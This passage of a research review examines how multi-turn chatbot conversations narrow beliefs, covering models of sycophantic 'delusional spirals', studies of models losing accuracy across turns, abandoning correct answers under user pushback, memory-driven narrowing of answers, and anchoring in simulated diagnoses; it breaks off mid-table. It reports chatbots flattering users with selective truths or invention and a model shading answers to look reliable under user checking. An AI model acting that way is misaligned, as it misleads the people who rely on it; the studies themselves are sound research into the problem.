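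Some risk remained, especially from moderate flattery. With a chatbot that could make things up, the informed user's rate was significantly above the impartial level for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from π = 0.6 onwards as the flattery became obvious. A chatbot limited to true facts misled her more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery. If she concludes that the chatbot nearly always flatters, she discounts what it tells her and stays close to 50%, so her breadth remains at two hypotheses but she learns hardly anything.

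Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with a different kind of flattery. Two users start on opposite sides of a question, say at +1 and −1 on some scale. The chatbot has a noisy but honest estimate of the answer, and shifts what it tells each user by an amount β towards her side. Each user subtracts the shift she expects, β̄, and gives what remains a weight w. The gap between them changes by

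w × [2(β − β̄) − 2]

where the last 2 is the original gap. If w is one half and both expect exactly the flattery they get, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. With a shift of 0.5 that neither expects, it still shrinks to 1.5. It grows only if the unexpected shift is greater than 1, the distance of each user from the midpoint.

The two models disagree largely because they treat flattery differently. In Chandra and colleagues' main version, a flattering reply replaces the evidence entirely, whereas in Conlon and Schwardmann's it only shifts the evidence, so every message still contains some information about the world. Users in both models also become more certain, and the evidence justifies their increased certainty if they have judged the flattery correctly.

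Their experiment, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, supports the milder picture. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, this convergence disappeared, but the choices did not move significantly further apart. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as the model predicts if they are used to flattery and discount it. But two people can agree more while each considers fewer options, and the experiment measured only participants' choices and confidence.

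*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) formally models AI advice to voters. In the model, voters who better understand the chatbot's bias can interpret its advice better, but their understanding may also change what the chatbot communicates and can make the communication worse. Political distortion matters most when people's preferences and prior beliefs diverge, not when they coincide, as the usual idea of an echo chamber would suggest.

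### Evidence from outside the conversation

A user can also look things up or talk to other people. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside information to a model in which belief changes continuously. They describe belief by its log-odds, H, which is 0 at 50%, positive if the user leans towards the falsehood and negative if she leans towards the truth. Without outside information, and with a user who has no natural tilt either way, it changes at the rate

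dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback. Its strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her liking for flattery. The second term pulls her belief back towards 50%, and r is the rate at which she would switch between the two views on her own. Near 50%, sinh H is almost equal to H, so the pull is stronger if a is less than 2r and the feedback is stronger if a is greater.

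If r is 0.5 and a is 2, a small lean towards the falsehood grows until she is about 90% sure of it, and then stops. Both models predict that flattery narrows beliefs, but in this one breadth falls from 2 and levels off at about 1.4, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's model it keeps approaching 1. Ghosh and colleagues assume the pull towards 50%, so an observed plateau could have other causes.

Outside evidence adds a steady push towards the truth. In this example, a push of more than about 0.9, in the units of dH/dt, removes the resting point on the false side, and the user comes to believe the truth. A weaker push makes her somewhat less confident but leaves her believing the falsehood. An occasional correction might therefore have little lasting effect, though no one has measured the quantities that determine the threshold.

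Other people help correct a user's false belief only if some of them are better informed. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), each user talks to a chatbot and is also drawn towards the opinions of her neighbours in a social network. When all users had the same bias, the network stayed in the false belief. It escaped when a few well-connected "teachers" moved steadily towards the truth. The model's assumptions partly guarantee this result, since the teachers ignore everyone else and so can't be talked out of what they learn. The same paper summarises a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot adapts its flattery to how satisfied the user is, which speeds up the spiral into false belief.

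People also choose which answers to check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's question as advertised. A reliable chatbot relies more on its own evidence and less on what the user already thinks, so its answers tend to be further from her view. A less reliable one therefore gains by exaggerating that distance. Suppose the advertised chatbot gives its own evidence a weight of 0.9 and the actual one gives it 0.4. If nobody checks, the best policy is to place each answer √(0.9/0.4) = 1.5 times as far from the user's view as the evidence warrants. If users check all answers at the same rate, the chatbot exaggerates less but does not stop.

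Flattery appears when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. The best policy is then to move some answers closer to what the user already believes, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. The shop owner might look up the dates of the roadworks if the chatbot blamed them, but accept without checking that her prices were too high. Outside evidence would then reach her mainly when the chatbot disagreed with her. Cheng and Reshidi analyse the best policy for single answers, so their result gives a reason for flattery but does not cover its effects over a conversation.

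### How often it happens

Chandra and colleagues show that flattery is sufficient to cause a spiral, even in a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so we don't need to assume wishful thinking or carelessness to explain one. But the percentages in their simulations don't estimate how many real users will spiral. They chose the strength of the evidence, the length of the conversation and the 99% threshold arbitrarily, though they report that the pattern across conditions doesn't depend strongly on these choices.

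The value of π is especially uncertain. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues take a range of 50% to 70% from tests by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. Batista and Griffiths cite the same tests as finding that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but that in only 14.7% they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Since flattery in the model disregards the truth, the second figure may be the better guide. A user who is almost certain of the falsehood hears more support for it than contradiction only if π is above one sixth, or about 17%, which lies between the two figures.

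Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist spirals. This is plausible for the informed user, who rarely spiraled. It is less convincing for the naive user, who treats a hundred replies from one source as a hundred impartial reports. A real person might lose interest, distrust the chatbot from the start or give its tenth similar argument little weight. That person would be harder to mislead than the naive user, despite being worse at statistical reasoning.

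Chat logs can show whether what these models assume happens in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of delusional users and finds that 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds that mutual influence between user and chatbot explains such logs better than influence in only one direction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Bayesian feedback to whole populations whose beliefs return to them through language models' training data.

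### New hypotheses and framings

All the Bayesian models here assume a complete list of hypotheses from the start. No evidence can raise the probability of an explanation that starts at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability. If the truth is missing from the list, even a chatbot that samples from the real world will make the user more and more certain of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. Suppose the shop owner was losing customers because her card reader was broken, but she had never thought of this until the chatbot suggested it at turn 8. Her breadth would increase, but a model limited to her five original explanations could not represent the increase.

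Narrowing is therefore partly built into such models. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the average entropy of users' beliefs can never rise from one round to the next, whatever numbers are used. A user may temporarily become less certain if an example contradicts their favourite hypothesis, but no user adds a new one. A real conversation can lose some explanations and gain others, so whether it narrows depends on which happens more.

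Framings are even harder to include. To update on an example, the user needs p(d|h), the probability of seeing that example if the hypothesis were true. "How should the shop lower its prices?" is neither true nor false, so no example has a probability given that question. The question also can't change in Chandra and colleagues' model, because both facts in every round bear on the same one.

A model of framings would need a rule for how the user and chatbot choose their next question and which facts that question leads them to look up. In such a model, even if the chatbot never flattered the user and she reasoned correctly about every fact she received, she could still miss the roadworks because neither of them asked about the street.

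## Scripted conversations that test how models treat their own history

Researchers can control the user's side of a conversation, even though nobody can write down the rules by which a language model picks its replies. If the user's messages always contain the same facts, and only their order or division into turns changes, a different final answer must come from how the model used the earlier turns or from chance. Repeated runs average out the effect of chance.

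The idea that an early value pulls later judgments toward it comes from experiments on people. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked the participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

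In another of their experiments, the anchor came from the participants' own calculations. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

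Lou and Sun (2024) found in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* that biased hints also shifted models' answers, and that telling a model to ignore the hint or reason step by step was not enough to prevent this. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies can also anchor it, as happened with the students.

### One instruction in several messages

Laban and Hayashi found the average drop of 39% by testing what happens when a model can start answering too soon. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The speed, the target and the melting follow in separate messages.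 A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces, chose which one to reveal next and reworded it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so that model could try several times, but it had only one attempt when given the complete instruction. A third version listed all the pieces in a single message, to check that splitting the instruction had not lost information.

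The fifteen models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and ranged from the small Llama 3.1-8B to o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. Each model attempted each version of an instruction ten times. When the pieces came together in a list, the models kept 95% of their score on the original instructions, so most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their replies were a third longer on average. Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

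The paper divides the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, which describes a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, so that good and bad runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points out of 100. Making the model's choice of words as predictable as possible hardly helped in conversation. GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points for complete instructions but stayed at around 30 in conversation, since one different word in an early turn can change everything that follows.

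Laban and Hayashi trace the failures to four habits. Models commit to an answer too early, and they build on their incorrect attempts instead of starting again, which makes the final answers bloated. They also give the first and last turns too much weight compared with the middle ones, and they write long replies whose assumptions they later confuse with the user's requirements. Because the models chose when to answer, these findings are less conclusive than those from an experiment that made some models wait.

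The remedies provide firmer evidence. Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of repeating the user's information, on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with every message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |
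| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The final message in the last row contains everything in the list, and the main difference is the conversation before it. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. Missing information cannot explain this gap, so the earlier turns must be lowering the scores. A final recap recovered about half of the loss, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating the pieces at every turn is more practical, and recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation.

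The number of turns mattered surprisingly little. Laban and Hayashi split 31 of the instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on each version. Both models were already much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made no major difference. This supports the claim that early turns determine later ones more than it supports the claim of a steady decline. Length alone did no harm in a translation task in which every turn added two sentences. The models scored about as well as when they received the whole document at once, presumably because a new sentence did not require them to revise earlier translations.

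All of these scores measure answer quality, and nobody counted how many interpretations of the task a model was still considering. The higher unreliability means that separate conversations produced more varied results, although the model may have committed to a single interpretation early in each one. Comparing only final answers across conversations could therefore make a model seem to consider more interpretations even when it had come to consider fewer within each conversation.

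Laban's team has since repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The loss was down to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to a February 2026 news item in The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The real improvement may be smaller than it appears, because The Decoder describes a comparison with the list of pieces, and the original loss by that standard was about 36%.

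### A user who never objects

If a model in this test answers that Jay needs three hours, the simulated user mentions that snowballs melt, without saying that the answer is wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a model can easily take such a reply as acceptance of its guess. They consider the early guess reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and users expect a provisional answer rather than a string of questions. They attribute the failure to a misunderstanding between the user and the model.

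They express this by splitting the probability of a reply R, given the context C, into two factors:

P(R|C) = Σ P(R|I) × P(I|C)

The sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. The first factor is the probability that the model gives this reply given that intention, and the second is the probability it assigns to the intention. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the second factor. They argue that when the context is ambiguous, the model defaults to the intentions of an average user, and that a larger model only gets better at imitating that average. As evidence, they cite the similar losses in Laban and Hayashi's results, where every model kept between half and two thirds of its score, whatever its size.

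Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap on their own, because the context lacks the necessary information. The context does lack information in the early turns, but by the end the user has revealed every piece, and the same pieces in a single list are enough for a good answer. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can close most of the gap. It tested five models, using their own answers to complete instructions as the only examples of correct answers.

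Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second model, the mediator, rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request. A third model writes guidelines for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. On four of the six tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% when it received complete instructions, 48.5% when it received them one piece per turn, and 72.6% when the mediator rewrote the conversation. With the mediator, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking improved from 60.8% to 81.9% and GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 73.9%. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7%, and a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5%.

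These results show that GPT-5.2 has the problem too, but not what causes it. Under one guideline, the mediator must take details only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". The mediator therefore both removes the model's earlier guesses and clarifies the user's wishes, and either change could produce the gain. None of the runs included a user who objected to a wrong guess, which would have tested the argument directly. Laban expects the problem to be worse with realistic users, because people also change their minds partway through.

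### Keeping an answer and giving it up

*Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces stick-or-switch, a test in which a scripted user keeps proposing other answers to multiple-choice medical questions. In the first turn, the model chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the user presents another wrong answer, without giving reasons, and asks whether the model will stick with its original choice or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out.

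Even a small risk of switching adds up over several turns. A model with a 95% chance of making the right choice at each of four turns has only an 81% chance of keeping its answer to the end. Guo and colleagues compared how often models kept their answer to the end with their accuracy when they saw all the options at once. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and fifteen open models on two sets of exam questions and one set of real clinical cases. On the American exam questions, average accuracy was 57% with all options at once, but only 41% of answers were kept to the end of the conversation. The drops on the other two sets were 14 and 17 points. GPT-5.2 lost at most 3 points on any set, while Llama 3.1-70B lost between 17 and 29.

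Without the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3, the average drop on the American exam questions is about 8 points instead of 16. These three models kept the right answer about 6% of the time on the American questions and about 13% of the time on the other two sets. Random choice between two options would give the right answer four times in a row 6.25% of the time and three times in a row 12.5% of the time. The models may therefore have been choosing at random at every turn, for example because they could not handle the format.

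Guo and colleagues also replaced the right answer with "none of the above". GPT-5.2 kept that answer through all the wrong suggestions for 70% of the American exam questions and 49% of the questions in each of the other sets. It was much more likely to give up a correct "none of the above" than a correct specific answer, which it defended almost perfectly. The size of the decline is unclear because the baseline column in the "none of the above" results repeats the accuracy figures from the first test.

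A shorter version tested whether models switch for good reasons. After a model had chosen "none of the above", the user offered either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer in 89% to 93% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong one in 4% to 21%. GPT-4o accepted the right answer just as often, but accepted a wrong one in 15% to 53% of cases. The three Qwen 3 models switched about half the time whether the answer offered was right or wrong, which again looks like chance.

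These results seem to contradict those of Laban and Hayashi. In the snowball problem, models stay with their earlier text although new information should change it, while in the medical test they abandon a correct answer as soon as the user mentions a different one. The user's last message may explain the difference. In the snowball problem, it adds a fact without questioning the earlier answer, so the model has to detect the conflict unprompted. In the medical test, it proposes a different answer and asks directly whether the model would switch. Laban and Hayashi's finding that models overweight both the first and the last turn also suggests that the two tendencies can coexist.

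The shop owner from the earlier example could see either tendency. Suppose she and the model have drafted a plan to lower her prices. If she then writes that the roadworks began in April, the model may keep the plan and fit the date into it. If she asks whether the roadworks could be to blame instead, the model may drop the pricing plan and start planning signs for the detour. In both cases it considers only one explanation, even after switching. This account is a guess, because the two studies used different kinds of task and neither tried both kinds of message at the end of the same conversation. There are also exceptions, since the "contextual inertia" that Chen and colleagues describe occurs even after a user has corrected the model.

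### Repetition from one turn to the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked inside models for signs of earlier turns in the conversation. They studied false answers, refusals and sycophancy in three open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each conversation had 20 turns, and each question resembled the one before.

Simhi and colleagues measure repetition by adding the probability that a behaviour recurs after a reply that showed it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that did not. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. On one set of harmful requests, the probabilities for refusal were 0.90 and 0.67, which add up to 1.57. This means the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal, but only 33% after any other reply. The average sum over all the behaviours was 1.31, with refusals repeating most and false answers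 least. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only on false answers and sycophancy, where their sums were between 0.99 and 1.40.

A repeated behaviour can still fade quickly. A model is 57 percentage points more likely to refuse immediately after a refusal than after a reply without one. If only the immediately preceding reply matters, this difference is multiplied by 0.57 with each further reply, so it is only 6 points five replies after the refusal. The effect probably lasts somewhat longer, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three steps back still had a small influence.

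For the open models, Simhi and colleagues also recorded the internal activity at the start of each answer as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for answers with and without a behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages, which was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and only 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with more repetition (rank correlation 0.78). When a model changed its behaviour between two replies, its internal activity turned only 77% of the way on average, as if it kept a trace of the previous state. The researchers call this a geometric trap.

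Similar questions can also produce similar answers without any influence from the conversation. A model will probably refuse two dangerous requests even if they are sent in separate chats. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topics kept changing, the angles stayed about the same but most of the repetition disappeared. The repetition may have dropped because a change of topic stops earlier turns from influencing the model, or just because neighbouring questions were no longer similar.

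A better test kept the question the same and varied only whether the previous reply had shown the behaviour. The sums for Llama 3.1-8B, the only model in this test, were between 1.03 and 1.20. Earlier replies therefore seem to influence later ones, but much of the repetition in the main results probably came from the order of the questions. None of the three behaviours measures breadth, since a model may keep refusing or flattering whether it considers few explanations or many.

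### How a long history changes stated positions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do, and then asked again. In some tests the model debated another model, or the other model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. The questions concerned moral dilemmas and requests that may be unsafe to answer. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

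Reading had a smaller effect. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the web, the changes ranged from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Individual arguments in the texts do not seem to explain the changes, which did not become consistently smaller when Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question. The overall slant of a text may therefore matter more than what it says about the question.

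The experiments also varied the number of rounds of persuasion from two to ten. The models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but their actions, such as which software tool they picked for a task, kept changing. Measuring only stated positions would have made the effect appear to end too early.

When a model changes its position, its range of views may widen or narrow. Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5's rating moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate. If we read these ratings as probabilities, a move from 80 to 51 raises the effective number of positions from about 1.6 to 2, because the model is now almost undecided. A move from 80 to 20 leaves it at 1.6, although the model has changed sides. The average does not distinguish between these cases, so the study shows that positions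 are unstable but does not show that they become narrower.

### History from earlier conversations

Many chatbots now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, so starting a new chat may remove an old answer but not what the model has stored about the person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. They sent 90 queries each on average, all in one continuous conversation. Jain and colleagues then gave these histories to five models and asked them for advice about personal conflicts.

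They had adapted the conflicts from ten posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the person had done anything wrong, according to GPT-4o. Its verdict matched the majority of three human raters in about four fifths of the replies they checked. The models received no history, the full conversation, or a memory profile, which is a short description of the user drawn from the conversation:

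| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanies the profile may matter more than the information about the user. The results for Llama 4 Scout are less informative because it produced gibberish with 38% of the conversations, which the researchers had to exclude. It also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some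 of its change may have come from context length.

The study also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, once with the student's history and once without it. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views. On average, the history made no significant difference. But when a model could correctly infer a student's views from the history, the ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could not. A model that learns how someone sees politics may therefore begin to frame issues the same way. The ratings only measure how closely an explanation seemed to match a student's views, though, and an explanation that seems to match can still include several points of view.

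Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured breadth directly in *MemBubble*. They started with 1,000 real chatbot conversations in which a user had shown a lasting preference, such as writing a certain kind of program in Python. They mixed each with up to 50 unrelated conversations from other people to create a longer history. Then they asked an open question from the same category but about a different situation, such as which programming language would suit another kind of project. The user's preferred option was still a reasonable answer, but the question didn't call for it.

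Each model answered every question ten times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash grouped together answers that would be equally useful to the user. Without any history, GPT-6-Sol's ten answers fell into an average of 3.67 groups. With the full history in its context, they fell into 3.54. With five memory systems, which store past conversations or notes on them and retrieve whatever seems relevant to a new question, the average ranged from 2.16 to 2.81. GPT-6-Sol's effective number of answers fell from about 2.8 without memory to 1.6 with the system that reduced variety most.

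The other models were GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3-flash and Llama 3.3-70B. Across all six, memory reduced the number of groups by 25% on average. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without any history. The full history left the average number of groups almost unchanged, although Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 3.58 to 2.87. A long context therefore does not narrow answers by itself. The narrowing seems to come from selecting a few facts about the user and placing them next to the question, which may also be why the short profiles had a large effect in Jain and colleagues' study.

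Whether this narrowing is unjustified depends partly on what the user wants, since someone who likes Python may be glad to hear it recommended again. Tan and colleagues chose new situations so that the old preference would not be an obvious guide, but they concede that its relevance is debatable in individual cases. Instructing the model to give diverse answers did little to restore variety. Rewording the question ten times increased variety under every condition, but answers with memory remained less varied than answers without it.

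Tan and colleagues also varied the amount of unrelated history, using 200 of the questions and GPT-5.6-Luna. With no unrelated history, the four memory systems in this test reduced breadth by 1.24 to 1.39 groups compared with no memory. With 100 unrelated conversations, they reduced it by 0.40 to 0.93 groups. The loss shrank overall for all four systems, though not perfectly steadily for two of them. If breadth kept shrinking as history accumulated, we would expect the loss to grow.

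A simple explanation is that the relevant preference was diluted, because it appeared in only one conversation per history and made up less of the stored material as unrelated conversations were added. A user who returned to the same subject every week would instead keep adding relevant material for the system to retrieve. Tan and colleagues also fixed the histories in advance, so a narrow answer could not lead the user to ask a narrower question next.

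## Diagnostic dialogues where the competing hypotheses are known

A doctor's guess about an illness influences her next question, and so the evidence she collects. This could not happen in tests where researchers decided in advance what the model would be told. Diagnosis also makes hypotheses easy to count, because a differential diagnosis is a list of the illnesses that might still explain a patient's symptoms. Researchers who invent a patient know which illnesses belong on the list and which symptoms point to each of them.

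But doctors are supposed to shorten this list, so a test has to distinguish justified from unjustified narrowing. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *MTDiag*, illustrate the difference with two dialogues that begin identically, with a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. In one dialogue, the model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision. The patient confirms these symptoms, and the model gives the right diagnosis. In the other, the model assumes a migraine or tension headache and asks about stress, screen time, drinking enough water and family history. It diagnoses a tension headache, and nothing the patient has told it points to arteritis.

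Chouayfati and colleagues call a model anchored if all the symptoms it asks about belong to one wrong diagnosis. Premature closure, the medical term for premature commitment, means giving a diagnosis before asking about enough of the symptoms that diagnosis requires. Researchers can check for both in a transcript without knowing what the model believed. The two headache dialogues only illustrate the method, because the team left the comparison of models to later work.

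### Questions that follow the opening complaint

*CLIMB* gives most of its simulated patients two to four illnesses at once, so settling on a single illness is usually a mistake. The models playing the doctor could ask up to 20 questions. They were told that a patient may have several illnesses and that they should not stop after finding one.

The opening complaint usually came from the patient's most severe illness, which would be a good reason to pursue that illness first. To separate this from anchoring, the researchers kept only the 54 patients who had another illness of the same severity. Four open models each questioned all 54 patients, for a total of 216 consultations. After every answer, a fresh copy of the model (the reader) listed the illnesses that the transcript supported.

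| | Illness behind the opening complaint | Equally severe second illness |
|---|---|---|
| First appears on the reader's list (median) | after 4 questions | after 11 questions |
| Never appears before the doctor stops | 31% (interval 23 to 38) | 46% (interval 37 to 55) |

The opening illness's lead on this list grew from 8 percentage points (interval 3 to 13) to 16 (interval 2 to 29). The doctors stopped after a median of 12 questions, so they had many questions left.

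Because the reader never saw the doctor's guesses, *CLIMB* attributes the widening gap to the doctor's questions, which followed the opening illness. It is fairly certain that there was a gap, but less certain that it widened, since a constant gap of 10 points would fit both intervals. The reader was also a copy of the doctor model and saw the opening complaint first, so it may have been biased in the same direction.

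Most of this is a failure to widen the search. In almost half of the consultations, the second illness never appeared on the list, so it could not have been dropped. But of the true diagnoses that a reader had listed at some earlier point, 18% were missing from the list when the doctor stopped. Some of these losses are probably chance, because two readings of the same transcript can differ.

A separate experiment tested the effect of the opening directly. The researchers created 195 patients, each with two equally severe illnesses, and GPT-5.6 questioned each patient twice. The first consultation opened with three findings from one illness, and the second with three from the other. GPT-5.6 diagnosed the opening illness in 65% of consultations and the other illness in 32%. It diagnosed only the opening illness in 47% of consultations, and both illnesses in only 17%. Gemma-4, a smaller open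 model, showed about half the difference (58% against 41%). Since the patients were the same in both consultations, the opening must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that early turns influence later ones, although part of the effect is legitimate, because the opening gave the model three real findings about one illness and it had to discover the other through its questions.

In another group of 97 patients, the researchers replaced two opening symptoms specific to the first illness with two that both illnesses share. GPT-5.6 then named the second illness in 51% of consultations, up from 37%. It named both illnesses in 32%, up from 27%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The change in symptoms largely led the model to name the second illness instead of the first, rather than alongside it.

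### Longer consultations

GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions. When the researchers made it continue to 20, a fresh reading of the transcript produced an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two illnesses and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, so a count of hypotheses would have risen even though the model got hardly any closer to the full set of illnesses. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) also finds that longer consultations barely improve accuracy, because most models use the extra turns to ask more questions that reveal little. Only HuatuoGPT clearly benefited from the longer consultations.

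Some of the wrong diagnoses in *CLIMB* may be due to the simulated patient. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played the patients, and in a short screening test it answered correctly for only 83% of the symptoms they did not have. A doctor who asks more questions may therefore hear about more false symptoms. The simulated patients were also told to describe symptoms only when asked, whereas a real patient might mention a second problem unprompted or object that the doctor has misunderstood.

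### Poor questions and poor reading

In one of the *CLIMB* experiments, GPT-5.6 picked its questions from a menu of 49, and a program, rather than a simulated patient, answered them from the patient's record. Of the patients, 168 had one respiratory illness and 168 had two, drawn from a list of seven illnesses. For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree, a program that always picks the question that best separates the remaining possibilities. They also trained a statistical program to make a diagnosis from any set of answers. The table gives the share of patients whose diagnosis was exactly right, with no illness missing or added.

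| Source of the evidence | Diagnosis by | One illness | Two illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | statistical program | 74% | 46% |
| Decision tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47% | 23% |
| Decision tree's questions | statistical program | 89% | 73% |
| Full record | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 26% |
| Full record | statistical program | 86% | 79% |

The statistical program does not share GPT-5.6's biases as a reader, so its results reflect the quality of the questions. It did 15 points better with the tree's questions than with GPT-5.6's for patients with one illness, and 27 points better for patients with two. GPT-5.6 almost always asked all 20 questions, while the tree needed an average of 7.5 for patients with two illnesses. Over the same number of questions, each of the tree's questions gave about twice as much information about these patients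 (0.53 bits against 0.26, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). Poor questions are therefore part of the problem, and they do more damage when the patient has a second illness.

But GPT-5.6 lost even more by misreading the evidence. With the full record of a patient with two illnesses, it was exactly right in 26% of cases, compared with 79% for the statistical program. Although GPT-5.6 had asked too narrowly, too narrow a view does not explain most of these errors, since it named only one illness for 10% of these patients and three or more for 38%. The statistical program had an advantage no doctor has, because it learned from thousands of patients generated in the same way as those in the test.

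### Evidence that arrives without questions

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, did not let models choose what to ask. They split each of the 1,035 multiple-choice cases in their benchmark, MINT, into about nine pieces and gave them to eleven models one piece at a time. In one version, the model received the diagnostic question and the possible answers first, with instructions to wait until it had enough information before answering. In the other, the question came last.

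When the question came first, the models gave more than 55% of their first answers within two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered before receiving any information about the patient in 99.9% of cases. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. The next table shows accuracy on the largest set of cases for six models that nearly always gave an answer.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
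|---|---|---|---|---|
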